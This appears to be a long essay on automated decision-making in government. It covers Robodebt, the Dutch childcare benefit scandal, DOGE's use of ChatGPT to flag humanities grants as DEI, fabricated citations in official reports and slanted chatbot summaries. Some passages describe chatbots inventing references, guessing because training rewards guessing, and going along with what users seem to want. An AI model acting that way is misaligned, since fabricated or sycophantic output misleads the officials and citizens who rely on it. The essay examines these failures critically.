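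As the National Anti-Corruption Commission explained in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department invited recipients to show that the inference drawn from the average was wrong, and demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so. This reversed the burden of proof. A mismatch between tax records and reported earnings can be a good reason to ask someone about their income, but Robodebt treated it as proof of a debt unless the person could show otherwise. The scheme covered income from 2010–11 onwards, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might need payslips that were six years old, perhaps from a café that had since closed.

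In November 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In March 2015 the Cabinet's budget committee approved the scheme, which was part of one of 51 social services proposals. The Royal Commission that later investigated found that the proposal mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle.

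The officials who had objected got misleading answers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while the two departments were preparing the proposal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017, after public criticism. The Royal Commission found that officials told the Ombudsman's office that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging in response to the objection, and that Social Services therefore no longer thought the law needed to change. Both statements were false. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. In April 2017, the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law. Human Services, which had paused the scheme in January, restarted it.

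Some of the people with most influence over Robodebt knew of the legal objection and concealed it, so the scheme is a poor example of officials trusting a computer simply because it was a computer. In the preface to her report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Royal Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion", but also of how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal. Her findings about the departments' lawyers, whom she called "compromised", fit both descriptions. *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (Neilson, 2023) describes how the Social Services legal team sought advice in 2017 to justify averaging when people were already questioning whether it was lawful.

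Recipients could appeal, and some won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that many first-tier decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019. Each decision settled one person's debt, and the department could accept it while sending the same letter to everyone else. Mothers told the Royal Commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

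In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful, and the scheme stopped soon afterwards. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the law on calculating income. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a second round of the litigation.

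The Royal Commission had referred six people to the anti-corruption commission, which reported in March 2026. It found, on the balance of probabilities, that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. Those four included Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. The anti-corruption commission did not refer anyone for prosecution, because key admissions made to it are not admissible in a criminal trial.

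The program did its arithmetic correctly, and a clerk working by hand from the tax records would also have reached A$6,630. But automation let the department raise the debt without any official first finding out when the woman had worked, which one phone call to her old employer would have settled.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare, usually in advance, and parents pay the rest as a personal contribution. The tax office, which ran the scheme, came to check whether parents could prove that they had paid the full cost on time, with complete paperwork. If part of a parent's contribution or even a signature was missing, the office set her allowance for the whole year at zero and reclaimed everything, although the money had already gone to the childcare centre.

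The legal scholar Michiel Scheltema gave a simplified example in an April 2019 lecture that several of the country's senior administrative judges attended. A parent receives an allowance of €10,000 and has to contribute €1,300, but can account for only €1,000 of the contribution. The tax office reclaims the whole €10,000. If it had reduced the allowance in proportion to the costs the parent could prove, the repayment would have been about €265.

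No statute clearly required this. *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), a parliamentary committee's report, traces the practice to a choice the tax office made in 2009. The office had asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, whether it could set the allowance at zero when a parent had paid no contribution. He answered that it could set a lower amount, that it should assess each case on its merits and that he saw room for a proportional award. He called the strict reading, which allowed an award of zero, "arguable". The tax office chose the strict reading because it thought it was dealing with fraud, and later applied it to administrative errors too.

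The legislature had also made the law rigid by omitting a hardship clause, which would have let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. In 2004 the advisers at the Council of State, which both reviews bills and contains the highest administrative court, recommended such a clause. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office with so many benefits to pay had to operate like a machine and that exceptions would get in the way. Parliament considered adding a clause but passed the law without one.

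#### What the judges decided

Parents who appealed usually lost. In June 2016 the Council of State ruled that the law left the tax office no room to weigh a parent's interests when setting the allowance or recovering the money. The general duty in Dutch law not to impose disproportionate harm therefore did not help the parent. The judges relied partly on a section under which a parent who has to repay owes the full amount. But that section doesn't determine how large the allowance should have been. Another section made the allowance depend on the costs of childcare, and for years the judges read it to mean that a parent who could not prove all the costs was entitled to nothing.

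On 23 October 2019 the same court changed its reading of the same statutes. It held that the tax office could award an allowance for the part of the costs a parent had paid, and that it had to consider whether the consequences for her were disproportionate. The judges had said for years that the law left them no choice, so their reversal is strong but not conclusive evidence that they did have a choice. One legal commentator thought the new reading needed "some argumentative acrobatics", and a law professor who reviewed the rulings for the committee doubted that the court would have changed its mind earlier even if the tax office had asked for a milder reading.

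The tax office defended its severity in court by arguing that if parents who overstated their costs only had to return the excess, they could gamble on not being checked. This is a serious argument, because if the office checks one claim in ten, a parent who claims €1,000 too much can expect to gain unless being caught costs her more than €9,000 on top of repaying the €1,000. But no penalty can deter a parent from an error she doesn't know she has made. The amount a parent lost also depended on the size of her allowance rather than the size of her error, and parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances. The judges eventually accepted that deterrence mattered, but not that it justified taking back the whole allowance from a parent who had paid part of the cost.

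People still disagree about what the judges knew. According to NL Times in *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023), Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the court, testified that the tax office had always said it would make a payment arrangement, and that the court had long been unaware that families were being ruined. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) that the administrative courts had known of the devastating results and ignored them. The court's rulings give some support to the inquiry's conclusion. In August 2013, the court heard a parent argue that repayment had caused her significant financial hardship, but rejected the argument because the law did not let the tax office waive the demand.

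#### What the software did

Until 2011 the tax office's computer system was so inadequate that the office could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later, by which time a parent might have several years of allowance to repay. A better system then allowed more checks before payment. The office used these checks much more after 2013, when the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected benefits with fake addresses.

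The new system included a statistical model trained on correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, to pick out suspect applications. Officials then checked these by hand and could ask for more documents. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office's use of nationality in the model had been improper and discriminatory, at least from March 2016 to October 2018.

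The score therefore influenced whom the office checked, but not how much it demanded. If the model had chosen applications at random, different parents would have been checked, but those with small errors would still have had to repay everything. If the tax office had applied the law proportionally from the start, the model would still have discriminated, but Scheltema's parent would have faced a bill of €265 instead of €10,000. The 2020 committee said little about the model because parliament had left risk profiles that included nationality outside the committee's remit. The 2024 inquiry examined such methods and found that they had made certain groups more likely to come under suspicion, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It also found that agencies had made matters worse by sharing unsubstantiated risk scores.

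Much of the selection did not depend on a score. An anti-fraud team investigated childcare organisations, and the tax office then stopped the allowances of whole groups of their clients without first assessing each parent. Its leading officials discussed an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach and the dilemma it created for the 20 per cent. The committee found no data to support either figure.

People also made the decision that financially ruined many parents in debt. A parent who owed money could normally get a repayment plan that suited her income, but not if the tax office thought the debt came from malice or gross negligence. She then had to repay it in 24 equal instalments, or about €417 a month for a debt of €10,000, and the office could seize her car or force the sale of her home if she didn't pay. Between 2012 and 2019 it put this label on some 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check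 of a random sample found the label unjustified by current criteria in 94 per cent of cases, because officials had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded a reason or had not told the parent what it was.

An official memo of February 2016 proposed applying the label automatically, without any verification, to parents who had to repay more than €3,000 in childcare allowance. The aim was to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The formula was as crude as any in the affair, and an office could apply it by hand from a list of names. The committee could not establish what became of the proposal.

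#### What ended it

Many people could see that something was wrong. Officials warned ministers about the size of the demands from 2012 onwards, and ministers questioned the approach without changing it. Each of the two ministries involved could say the other was responsible. In March 2017 an official inside the tax office recommended compensating parents in one group of cases, but the official's managers decided against it. The National Ombudsman made the same recommendation in August. The committee found that the government began to act only in June 2019, after questions from journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws. In October ministers decided to switch to proportional awards, two weeks before the court reversed itself, and the change took effect in December.

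By then the authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and removed hundreds of children from their homes, as NL Times reported in *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024). The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Three years later many parents were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple still fighting to get their children back from foster care.

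### From the front desk to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described the change behind such schemes before any of the Dutch allowance cases arose. It distinguished the street-level bureaucracy that Lipsky described from two other kinds. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials still handle cases but work through a computer that structures or proposes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles routine cases from start to finish, and the staff design and maintain the systems and answer questions.

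Their main example was Dutch student grants. Officials once knew most of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl should get less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department refused students he had seen arriving by car. The department bought its first computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s its officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Under a 1986 law, staff typed in forms and the computer decided. A person considered an application only if the student objected.

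Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a traffic sign was missing. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. The law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

Bovens and Zouridis thought discretion had moved to the system designers, legal policy staff and computer experts, who decide how to define a vague term or which databases to connect. For student grants, the designers had to turn the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading affects every case the rule covers, but it is easier to correct than many officers' scattered mistakes, because one change to the program can correct all later decisions.

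They saw benefits in this. A program isn't influenced by seeing a student arrive by car, and they cited research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when officials had full support from expert systems. They even wrote that computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law. That claim assumes that the program's instructions are lawful. In Robodebt, the program carried out its instructions very consistently, but the instructions were unlawful.

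The word "designer" can also wrongly suggest that the lost discretion passed only to programmers. The decisive choice in Robodebt was to divide annual pay by 26, and managers and policy officials took it through to Cabinet. In the Netherlands, it was a reading of the law that tax officials adopted and judges upheld. Bovens and Zouridis included legal staff among their designers, so their account can cover much of this. It fits New York less well, because the models there informed a policy decision about stations and did not replace officials who decided individual cases.

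Zouridis and Bovens's account explains the Dutch refusal of a hardship clause better. They observed that a law is easy to automate if it has the form "if this, then that", and hard if it requires an official to weigh several interests. Once an office has automated part of its work, it comes under pressure to make the rest of its rules fit. The cabinet wanted an office that operated like a machine, and it removed officials' discretion by statute before anyone had written a program that could remove it. Zouridis and Bovens (2020), with Marlies van Eck, later extended the account to organisations that use data science to decide where to direct their resources and interventions.

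When discretion moves from officials to the designers of a formula, one person's complaint is a weak way to correct the designers' decisions. A student who objected to a grant decision could get an official to review her file, but a new decision would not change the algorithm. The Australian tribunals cancelled one debt after another that had been calculated from averaged income, without changing the formula that produced them.

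## What happens when officials rely on a chatbot?

Once people knew that Robodebt divided annual pay by 26, they could work out why it charged people for debts they did not owe. When an official questions a chatbot, there is no such formula to check. The closest equivalent is the prompt, the instruction the official types in, and offices seldom publish their prompts. In a dispute over American humanities grants, however, a court obtained both the prompt and the chatbot's answers, and the officials who had used them had to testify.

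### The humanities grants

Congress set up the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to pay for work in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. An application normally goes to expert reviewers, then to the agency's staff, then to a council of private citizens, and finally to the chair, who has followed the council's advice more than 90 per cent of the time. The agency hardly ever terminated a grant. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only "a couple" of terminations, and the examples he recalled involved people who had broken the terms of their grants.

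In the first days of April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received notices terminating grants worth over $100 million in total. On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* that the terminations were unlawful. Her opinion reconstructs the procedure from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

Executive orders told agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects, as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the connection of each award from a four-year period as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that January to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties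 and had never worked in government or administered grants. They started with the staff's spreadsheet, and Fox then used ChatGPT to look for connections that the staff had not found in the grants marked "not applicable".

For each grant, Fox pasted in the short description from the spreadsheet and asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and followed by a brief explanation. The sheet of answers had more than 1,100 rows. Fox did not define DEI, and he admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read the applications or the expert reviews of them. When a lawyer asked Cavanaugh whether they had looked at the applications, he replied, "We did not." He considered the spreadsheet's descriptions thorough enough.

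Almost every part of this procedure made a "Yes" more likely. Humanities projects are usually about the history or culture of some group of people, so nearly all of them relate to diversity "at all". A limit of 120 characters leaves room for about twenty words, too few to weigh anything. The model also had to give its answer before its explanation. Language models write from left to right, so unless the model works through the question beforehand, the explanation supports an answer it did not help the model reach.

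ChatGPT labelled some projects as related to DEI for absurd reasons. It gave that label to a scholarly edition of ancient Roman laws because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It also labelled the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building codes. Its explanation for the plastics project mentioned diversity, equity or inclusion only in a hashtag at the end, and at about 180 characters it exceeded the length limit. A project to rescue decaying tapes of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 got the label because it would share "valuable cultural heritage". ChatGPT seems to have applied the label to a whaling museum's new pavilion solely because the museum had promised visitors an "inclusive" experience.

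McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. One would have held discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan. In the other, veterans and serving soldiers would have read literature about war, as would people in West Texas in separate forums. ChatGPT answered "Yes" to the first, because the project recognised the contributions of Chinese American veterans, and "No" to the second, because the project focused on veterans. The answers follow a rule of sorts, under which a project about veterans becomes a DEI project when the veterans belong to an ethnic minority. Nobody had written that rule down or decided that the government should adopt it. Hart's judge at least chose which features made something a vehicle, even if he did not notice that he was choosing, whereas Fox left the meaning of DEI to ChatGPT and did not find out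 which meaning it applied.

Fox also failed to use a language model's main advantage, its ability to use context. If he had given ChatGPT whole applications and a definition of DEI, it would probably have made fewer ridiculous mistakes. McMahon suspected another cause, that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that Fox and Cavanaugh wanted reasons to end grants, and had supplied them. Chatbots tend to go along with what a user seems to want. But ChatGPT answered "No" for the West Texas project, and the wording of the prompt is enough to explain most of the rest. Anyone could test this by running the same descriptions again with a definition and without the words "at all", because the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has made the spreadsheets available.

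#### The chairman's objection

One person, the agency's acting chairman Michael McDonald, did examine the output and object. He received spreadsheets that combined the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers, under the heading "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that a chatbot had written any of it. On 1 April he emailed Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project when the rationale itself made clear that it had no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation.

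McDonald's objection shows how easily a knowledgeable reader could find the mistakes. He did not need to see the applications or know that ChatGPT was involved. When he was shown more examples during his testimony, he said that one rationale mischaracterised its grant, a project to digitise old medical books with flaps that readers lift. He also did not think that digitising African American newspapers from California made a project DEI. But McDonald had no power to act on what he found, so this was not human oversight. The termination letters still went out under his name, which DOGE staff had typed at the bottom.

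The grant holders had even less chance to object. The version of the letter that McMahon reproduces mentions the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but not DEI or ChatGPT. The Boston Symphony Orchestra, which held the grant for the Pops tapes, could not have learned from such a letter that it needed to explain why concert recordings have nothing to do with diversity.

#### Did the officials defer to ChatGPT?

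Weizenbaum and other critics feared that officials would believe computers too readily. Fox and Cavanaugh may instead have used ChatGPT as cover for a decision they had already made.

Before first meeting the agency's leaders, Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted what he found into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He testified that he began the later review of the "not applicable" grants to find more grants to terminate. McDonald understood that the aim was to cancel as many of the previous administration's grants as possible and start again. DOGE eventually listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40, many of them archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

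Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be kept. McMahon counted 1,057 terminated grants with the DEI label, so several hundred others were terminated without it. Even if ChatGPT had answered "No" about the Boston tapes, the project would probably have lost its money.

That is strong evidence that ChatGPT did not cause the mass termination, but it doesn't explain why the silliest rationales stayed in the spreadsheet. Someone who wanted only a respectable excuse would have removed them, because they made the others look worse. Fox copied ChatGPT's answers into his lists word for word. He called them an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one grant that he had spared because he read the rationale and disagreed with it.

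When lawyers took Fox through some of the rationales, he defended them. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. ChatGPT had labelled it DEI because the massacre affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, saying that the film was "focused on a singular race". He may have believed this in March 2025 or worked it out when he had to justify himself under oath, but in either case he was applying much the same crude test as ChatGPT.

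Most likely, then, the officials had already decided to end nearly everything and let ChatGPT supply the reasons, which they accepted without examining them. They could both rely on the output and use it as cover, since an official who already wants the answer "Yes" has less reason than anyone to check it. The case is therefore weak evidence for automation bias in its usual sense, in which a person follows a wrong output but would have decided correctly without it. Experiments can distinguish this bias from the use of output as cover, because the experimenter knows what people would have decided without the output.

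ChatGPT gave a reason for every grant, whereas a keyword search produces only a list of names. A person spending five minutes on each grant would need over 90 hours to read more than 1,100 descriptions and write a sentence about each, and far longer to read the applications properly. ChatGPT's sentences made it look as if somebody had assessed each project, but they were not semantic judgements, because no person had arrived at them by thinking about the project. Before chatbots, an official who wanted a thousand individual reasons had to find people to write them, and some of those people might have objected.

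Sorting a thousand descriptions with a chatbot is a reasonable way to begin if somebody then reads the files of the grants it picks out, but nobody did this. In the officials' favour, McMahon accepted that a new government may change what it pays for, and the expert reviewers who had approved the projects were not necessarily neutral about DEI. These arguments support a first pass only if a real review follows.

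#### "The devil made me do it"

The government argued in court that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT, not the government. McMahon compared this to the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones, who excused her behaviour by saying, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". She added that lawyers who had filed briefs citing cases invented by AI could have made the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment.

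This case was easy in one respect, because the question Fox typed was itself objectionable. Another official might ask a neutral question, such as which projects are behind schedule, and get answers that put certain groups at a disadvantage for reasons she cannot see. McMahon's reasoning covers that official too. McMahon wrote that when the government adopts a chatbot's classifications as part of its official actions, they become the government's own "for constitutional purposes". Fox had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI would not discriminate by race, and in hundreds of rationales the only reason for the label was the race, sex or other protected trait of the people the project concerned.

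McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because they penalised viewpoints and an association with the previous administration, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had no legal power to end the grants. None of these rulings depends on the grants having been mischaracterised. She wrote that it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the government had ended grants for a forbidden reason. Ending grants from an accurate list of DEI projects, compiled by hand over six months, would also have been unlawful. The opinion is therefore good authority against officials who blame the chatbot, but it does not establish that officials must check a chatbot's output. The plaintiffs had originally also claimed that the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts use to strike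 down badly reasoned agency decisions, but McMahon declined to exercise jurisdiction over those claims.

The judge ordered the government to rescind the termination notices but did not require it to pay out the money immediately. The government appealed to the Second Circuit Court of Appeals on 6 July 2026, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the companion lawsuit. The case was still open in late August, so a higher court could still narrow or reverse the ruling.

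ChatGPT's part in the terminations came out only because people sued and a judge insisted on seeing the documents. The government first produced 27 documents as the complete record of its decision. They did not show how the grants were chosen or mention the keyword searches or ChatGPT. After Judge McMahon ordered a fuller search, the government handed over about 3,700 more. Without that order, the terminations would have looked like a very large but otherwise ordinary change of priorities.

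### References to works that do not exist

ChatGPT misdescribed the Roman laws and the Boston tapes, but both were real. In several policy documents, governments or their consultants have cited books, articles and court judgments that do not exist.

A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece, given everything before it. It learns from its training text what references look like. Suppose an official asks for research on how filing deadlines affect hospital patients. A likely continuation has two surnames common in that field, a recent year, a title built from the words of the question, and the name of a journal that publishes such work. If a real article is famous, its details appear thousands of times in the training text, and the model will usually reproduce them correctly. If the article is obscure or doesn't exist, the same process still produces something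 that looks like a reference. The model does not look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search engine or a library catalogue.

Training can make this worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses will score higher than one that answers "I don't know", even if only one guess in twenty is right. A developer who selects models on such tests will end up with one that guesses. Search tools help a good deal, because the model can cite a page it has found. But it may still cite a real article for a claim the article doesn't support, and an editor who checks only that the article exists won't notice.

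South Africa's government published a draft national AI policy in which at least six of the 67 references were to works that did not exist. It withdrew the draft in April 2026 and gazetted the withdrawal on 12 June. The ministry should have checked the references, even if it could reasonably skip more demanding checks on a draft. Looking them all up is tedious but simple, and at two minutes each would have taken a little over two hours. An editor who checked only ten at random would have had a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six, and checking twenty would have raised that to 89 per cent.

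Paying an outside expert does not guarantee that anyone checks the work. In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had commissioned for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations, and was meant to tell the government whether it was treating welfare recipients lawfully. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic work that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in *Amato*, one of the court cases over Robodebt. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model but did not blame it for the mistakes, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

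The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a claim can be correct even if its reference is false. But Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not been based on any particular source. If the authors had read a real study and garbled its title, they could have corrected the title. If they had to look for support after publishing the conclusion, readers have reason to wonder how they reached it.

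Deloitte had a similar problem in Canada, where it wrote a long health workforce plan for Newfoundland and Labrador, a province short of nurses and doctors. In November 2025 the Independent, a local news outlet, reported that at least four of the plan's citations were false. Some credited real researchers with papers they had never written. Deloitte Canada stood by its conclusions and said it had used AI only selectively, to support a small number of citations. If Deloitte reached its conclusions first and then used AI to find papers that agreed with them, those papers played no part in its reasoning, and the province could not have used them to test the advice it had paid for.

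In each of these cases, whoever drafted the text, a manager who approved it and an official who accepted it for the government could have looked up a reference before publication. They may all have taken the long list of sources as a sign that somebody else had done the research. That assumption was fairly safe when finding a real reference was usually easier than inventing a convincing one, but chatbots have made inventing one easier.

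The evidence of AI use is less direct in an American dispute over programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress funds these local programmes and reserves most of the money for approaches "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services announced new conditions requiring programmes to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a vaguely defined term for understanding how a healthy body works. On 19 August, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the policy in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). The judge inferred from the policy's citations that officials had used AI. This inference is weaker evidence than Fox's sworn account of his prompt, because careless people also get references wrong without AI.

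The court found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, by imposing conditions that Congress did not intend or that the department had not explained. This was the policy's main legal weakness, and it did not depend on a chatbot. On the evidence before the judge, programmes that teach only abstinence do not generally reduce teenage pregnancy, and the department acknowledged in its own announcements that there was almost no evidence on body literacy. Whatever happened in this case, officials with so little evidence for a policy are badly placed to use a chatbot for research. When real studies are scarce, a chatbot asked for supporting studies is more likely to invent them, and an official who badly wants the support may not check closely.

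We cannot tell from these cases how often government documents contain invented references. People found them because they went looking, or because they knew the field and did not recognise a title. Nobody has counted the documents in which officials used a chatbot and checked everything properly, and a false reference in a little-read report may go unnoticed for years. Invented references are also among the easiest mistakes to prove, because anyone can search for a title and find nothing, whereas an expert may need a day to show that a report describes a real study wrongly. Invented references therefore probably make up a smaller share of the errors in generated text than the known cases suggest, and the total number of errors is unknown.

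Withdrawing a document can also hide problems in its text. When South Africa withdrew its draft, people could see that the references were false. But a ministry that only replaces six references may keep the sentences a chatbot wrote around them, and it still won't have checked whether any evidence supports the policy.

### Summaries that contain no mistakes

A chatbot can influence a decision even when all its facts are correct. Officials have much more to read than they have time for, so a summary is an obvious thing to ask a chatbot for. Every summary leaves something out, and the choice of what to omit can affect what the reader thinks is important.

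Suppose a ministry asks the public about a stricter deadline for benefit claims and receives 3,000 replies. About 2,400 people say that the present rules are too lax, and 560 say that the new deadline is too short. The other 40 replies come from hospital social workers, who explain that patients on long stays will lose their benefits because nobody can file for them. A chatbot summarises the replies in one page. It correctly reports that most people favoured a stricter rule and a minority wanted more time, but because the hospital replies are just over 1 per cent of the total, it counts them with the minority or omits them. The minister reads the summary and approves the deadline, and long-stay patients lose their benefits as the social workers had warned.

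A human assistant might have made the same cut, and a tired one probably would have. Counting opinions is a legitimate part of summarising a consultation, but a single reply can matter because it reports a fact that nobody else knew. To recognise such a reply, the assistant has to think about what the deadline is for and how it could go wrong. The minister could tell a chatbot to look for unusual objections, and a good one might well find the hospital replies, but she would first have to suspect that there was something to look for. Mowshowitz worried in 1977 that some observations would never reach senior officials because they did not fit a record format. A chatbot accepts observations in any format, but a one-page summary can still leave them out.

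The wording of a summary matters as well as what it includes. "Residents opposed the closure" and "residents raised concerns about the closure" may both be fair descriptions of the same meeting, but a minister who reads the second will expect less trouble. A chatbot has to choose between them even if nobody has asked it to take a side. In 2026, researchers at Yale found that the summaries a chatbot writes by default, without instructions to favour any view, can shift readers' opinions. An official who wants a neutral briefing will normally ask for one without such instructions, and will have no reason to suspect a slant.

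Changing a reader's opinion does not necessarily change policy, because ministers also have firm views, colleagues who disagree with them and other documents to read. Human summaries are slanted too, but a minister who has worked with the same adviser for years may know his slant and allow for it. Chatbots may spread a slant on a new scale. Ten advisers in ten departments will probably have different slants, and their disagreements may reveal what each omitted. If all ten departments use the same chatbot, their briefings may be slanted the same way, which would make their agreement look like confirmation.

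A careful reader can catch an invented reference by looking it up, but the only sure way to find what an accurate summary has left out is to compare it with the original documents, which takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save. A ministry could have someone read a random sample of the replies, but a sample of 100 out of 3,000 would contain, on average, only one or two from the hospitals, and about a quarter of samples that size would contain none.

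## How often do officials accept a wrong output?

The dispute over the humanities grants could not show how much Fox trusted ChatGPT. Experiments can measure such reliance, but they also have to count the correct outputs that people reject, because rejecting every output can do as much damage as accepting every output.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose a program decides whether each claimant qualifies for a benefit, and an officer can let each decision stand or reverse it. Let e be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, a the share of those wrong decisions that the officer accepts, and r the share of the right decisions that she rejects. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

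e·a + (1 − e)·r.

The first term is the share of cases in which she lets the program's mistake through, and the second is the share in which she reverses a right decision. Without her, the share of wrong decisions would be e, so she improves matters only if e(1 − a) is greater than (1 − e)r, which means she corrects more mistakes than she introduces.

Suppose the program handles 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong, an error rate (e) of 10 per cent. The officer accepts 70 per cent of the wrong decisions and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. She corrects 30 mistakes but also reverses 45 of the 900 right decisions. The office ends up with 115 wrong decisions, or 11.5 per cent, compared with 100 if she had accepted every output. If she still caught 30 of the 100 mistakes, she could reject at most one in thirty right decisions without increasing the total number of errors.

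If the same officer reviewed a worse program that got 200 claims wrong, she would reduce the number of errors to 180. If the program got only 20 wrong, she would increase it to 63. So when an office buys a better program, a reviewer who used to reduce errors can start adding them, even though she works exactly as she did before.

Like the earlier count of late claims, the formula treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the first example, the officer still does more good than harm if the mistakes she corrects are, on average, more than one and a half times as bad as those she introduces. That could easily be the case if she mostly corrects wrongful refusals and mostly errs by paying people who narrowly fail to qualify. The formula also overstates the benefit of review when the output is an amount. An officer who rejects a wrong "no" is left only with "yes", but one who rightly distrusts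 a £62 reduction still has to work out the correct figure.

A high value of a can overstate automation bias, because a also counts mistakes the officer would have made without the program. If she accepts 70 wrong decisions but would have made the same mistake in 50 of those cases on her own, the program caused only 20 of the mistakes. Experimenters can separate the two kinds of mistake by having another group do the task without the computer, or by asking people for their own answer before they see the computer's.

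### From cockpits to public offices

Much of this research goes back to *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put students in front of a simulated cockpit. Half the students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and told them when to act. The others watched the instruments themselves. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. When it failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed about 41 per cent of those events, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although other instruments, which they knew to be completely reliable, contradicted it.

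Psychologists use the term "omission error" for a failure to act because the computer raised no alarm, and "commission error" for a wrong action that the computer recommended. A hotline worker makes an omission error if she ignores a worrying call about a child because the program rated it low. The benefits officer makes a commission error if she sends the letter about the £62 even though the file in front of her shows the figure is wrong.

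The students had little experience of flying, whereas officials usually have firm opinions about the cases they handle. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands that took such opinions into account. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants followed the algorithm no more often than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. They may still have deferred to either adviser without examining the prediction carefully, in which case a would be high whether the wrong advice came from a computer or a colleague.

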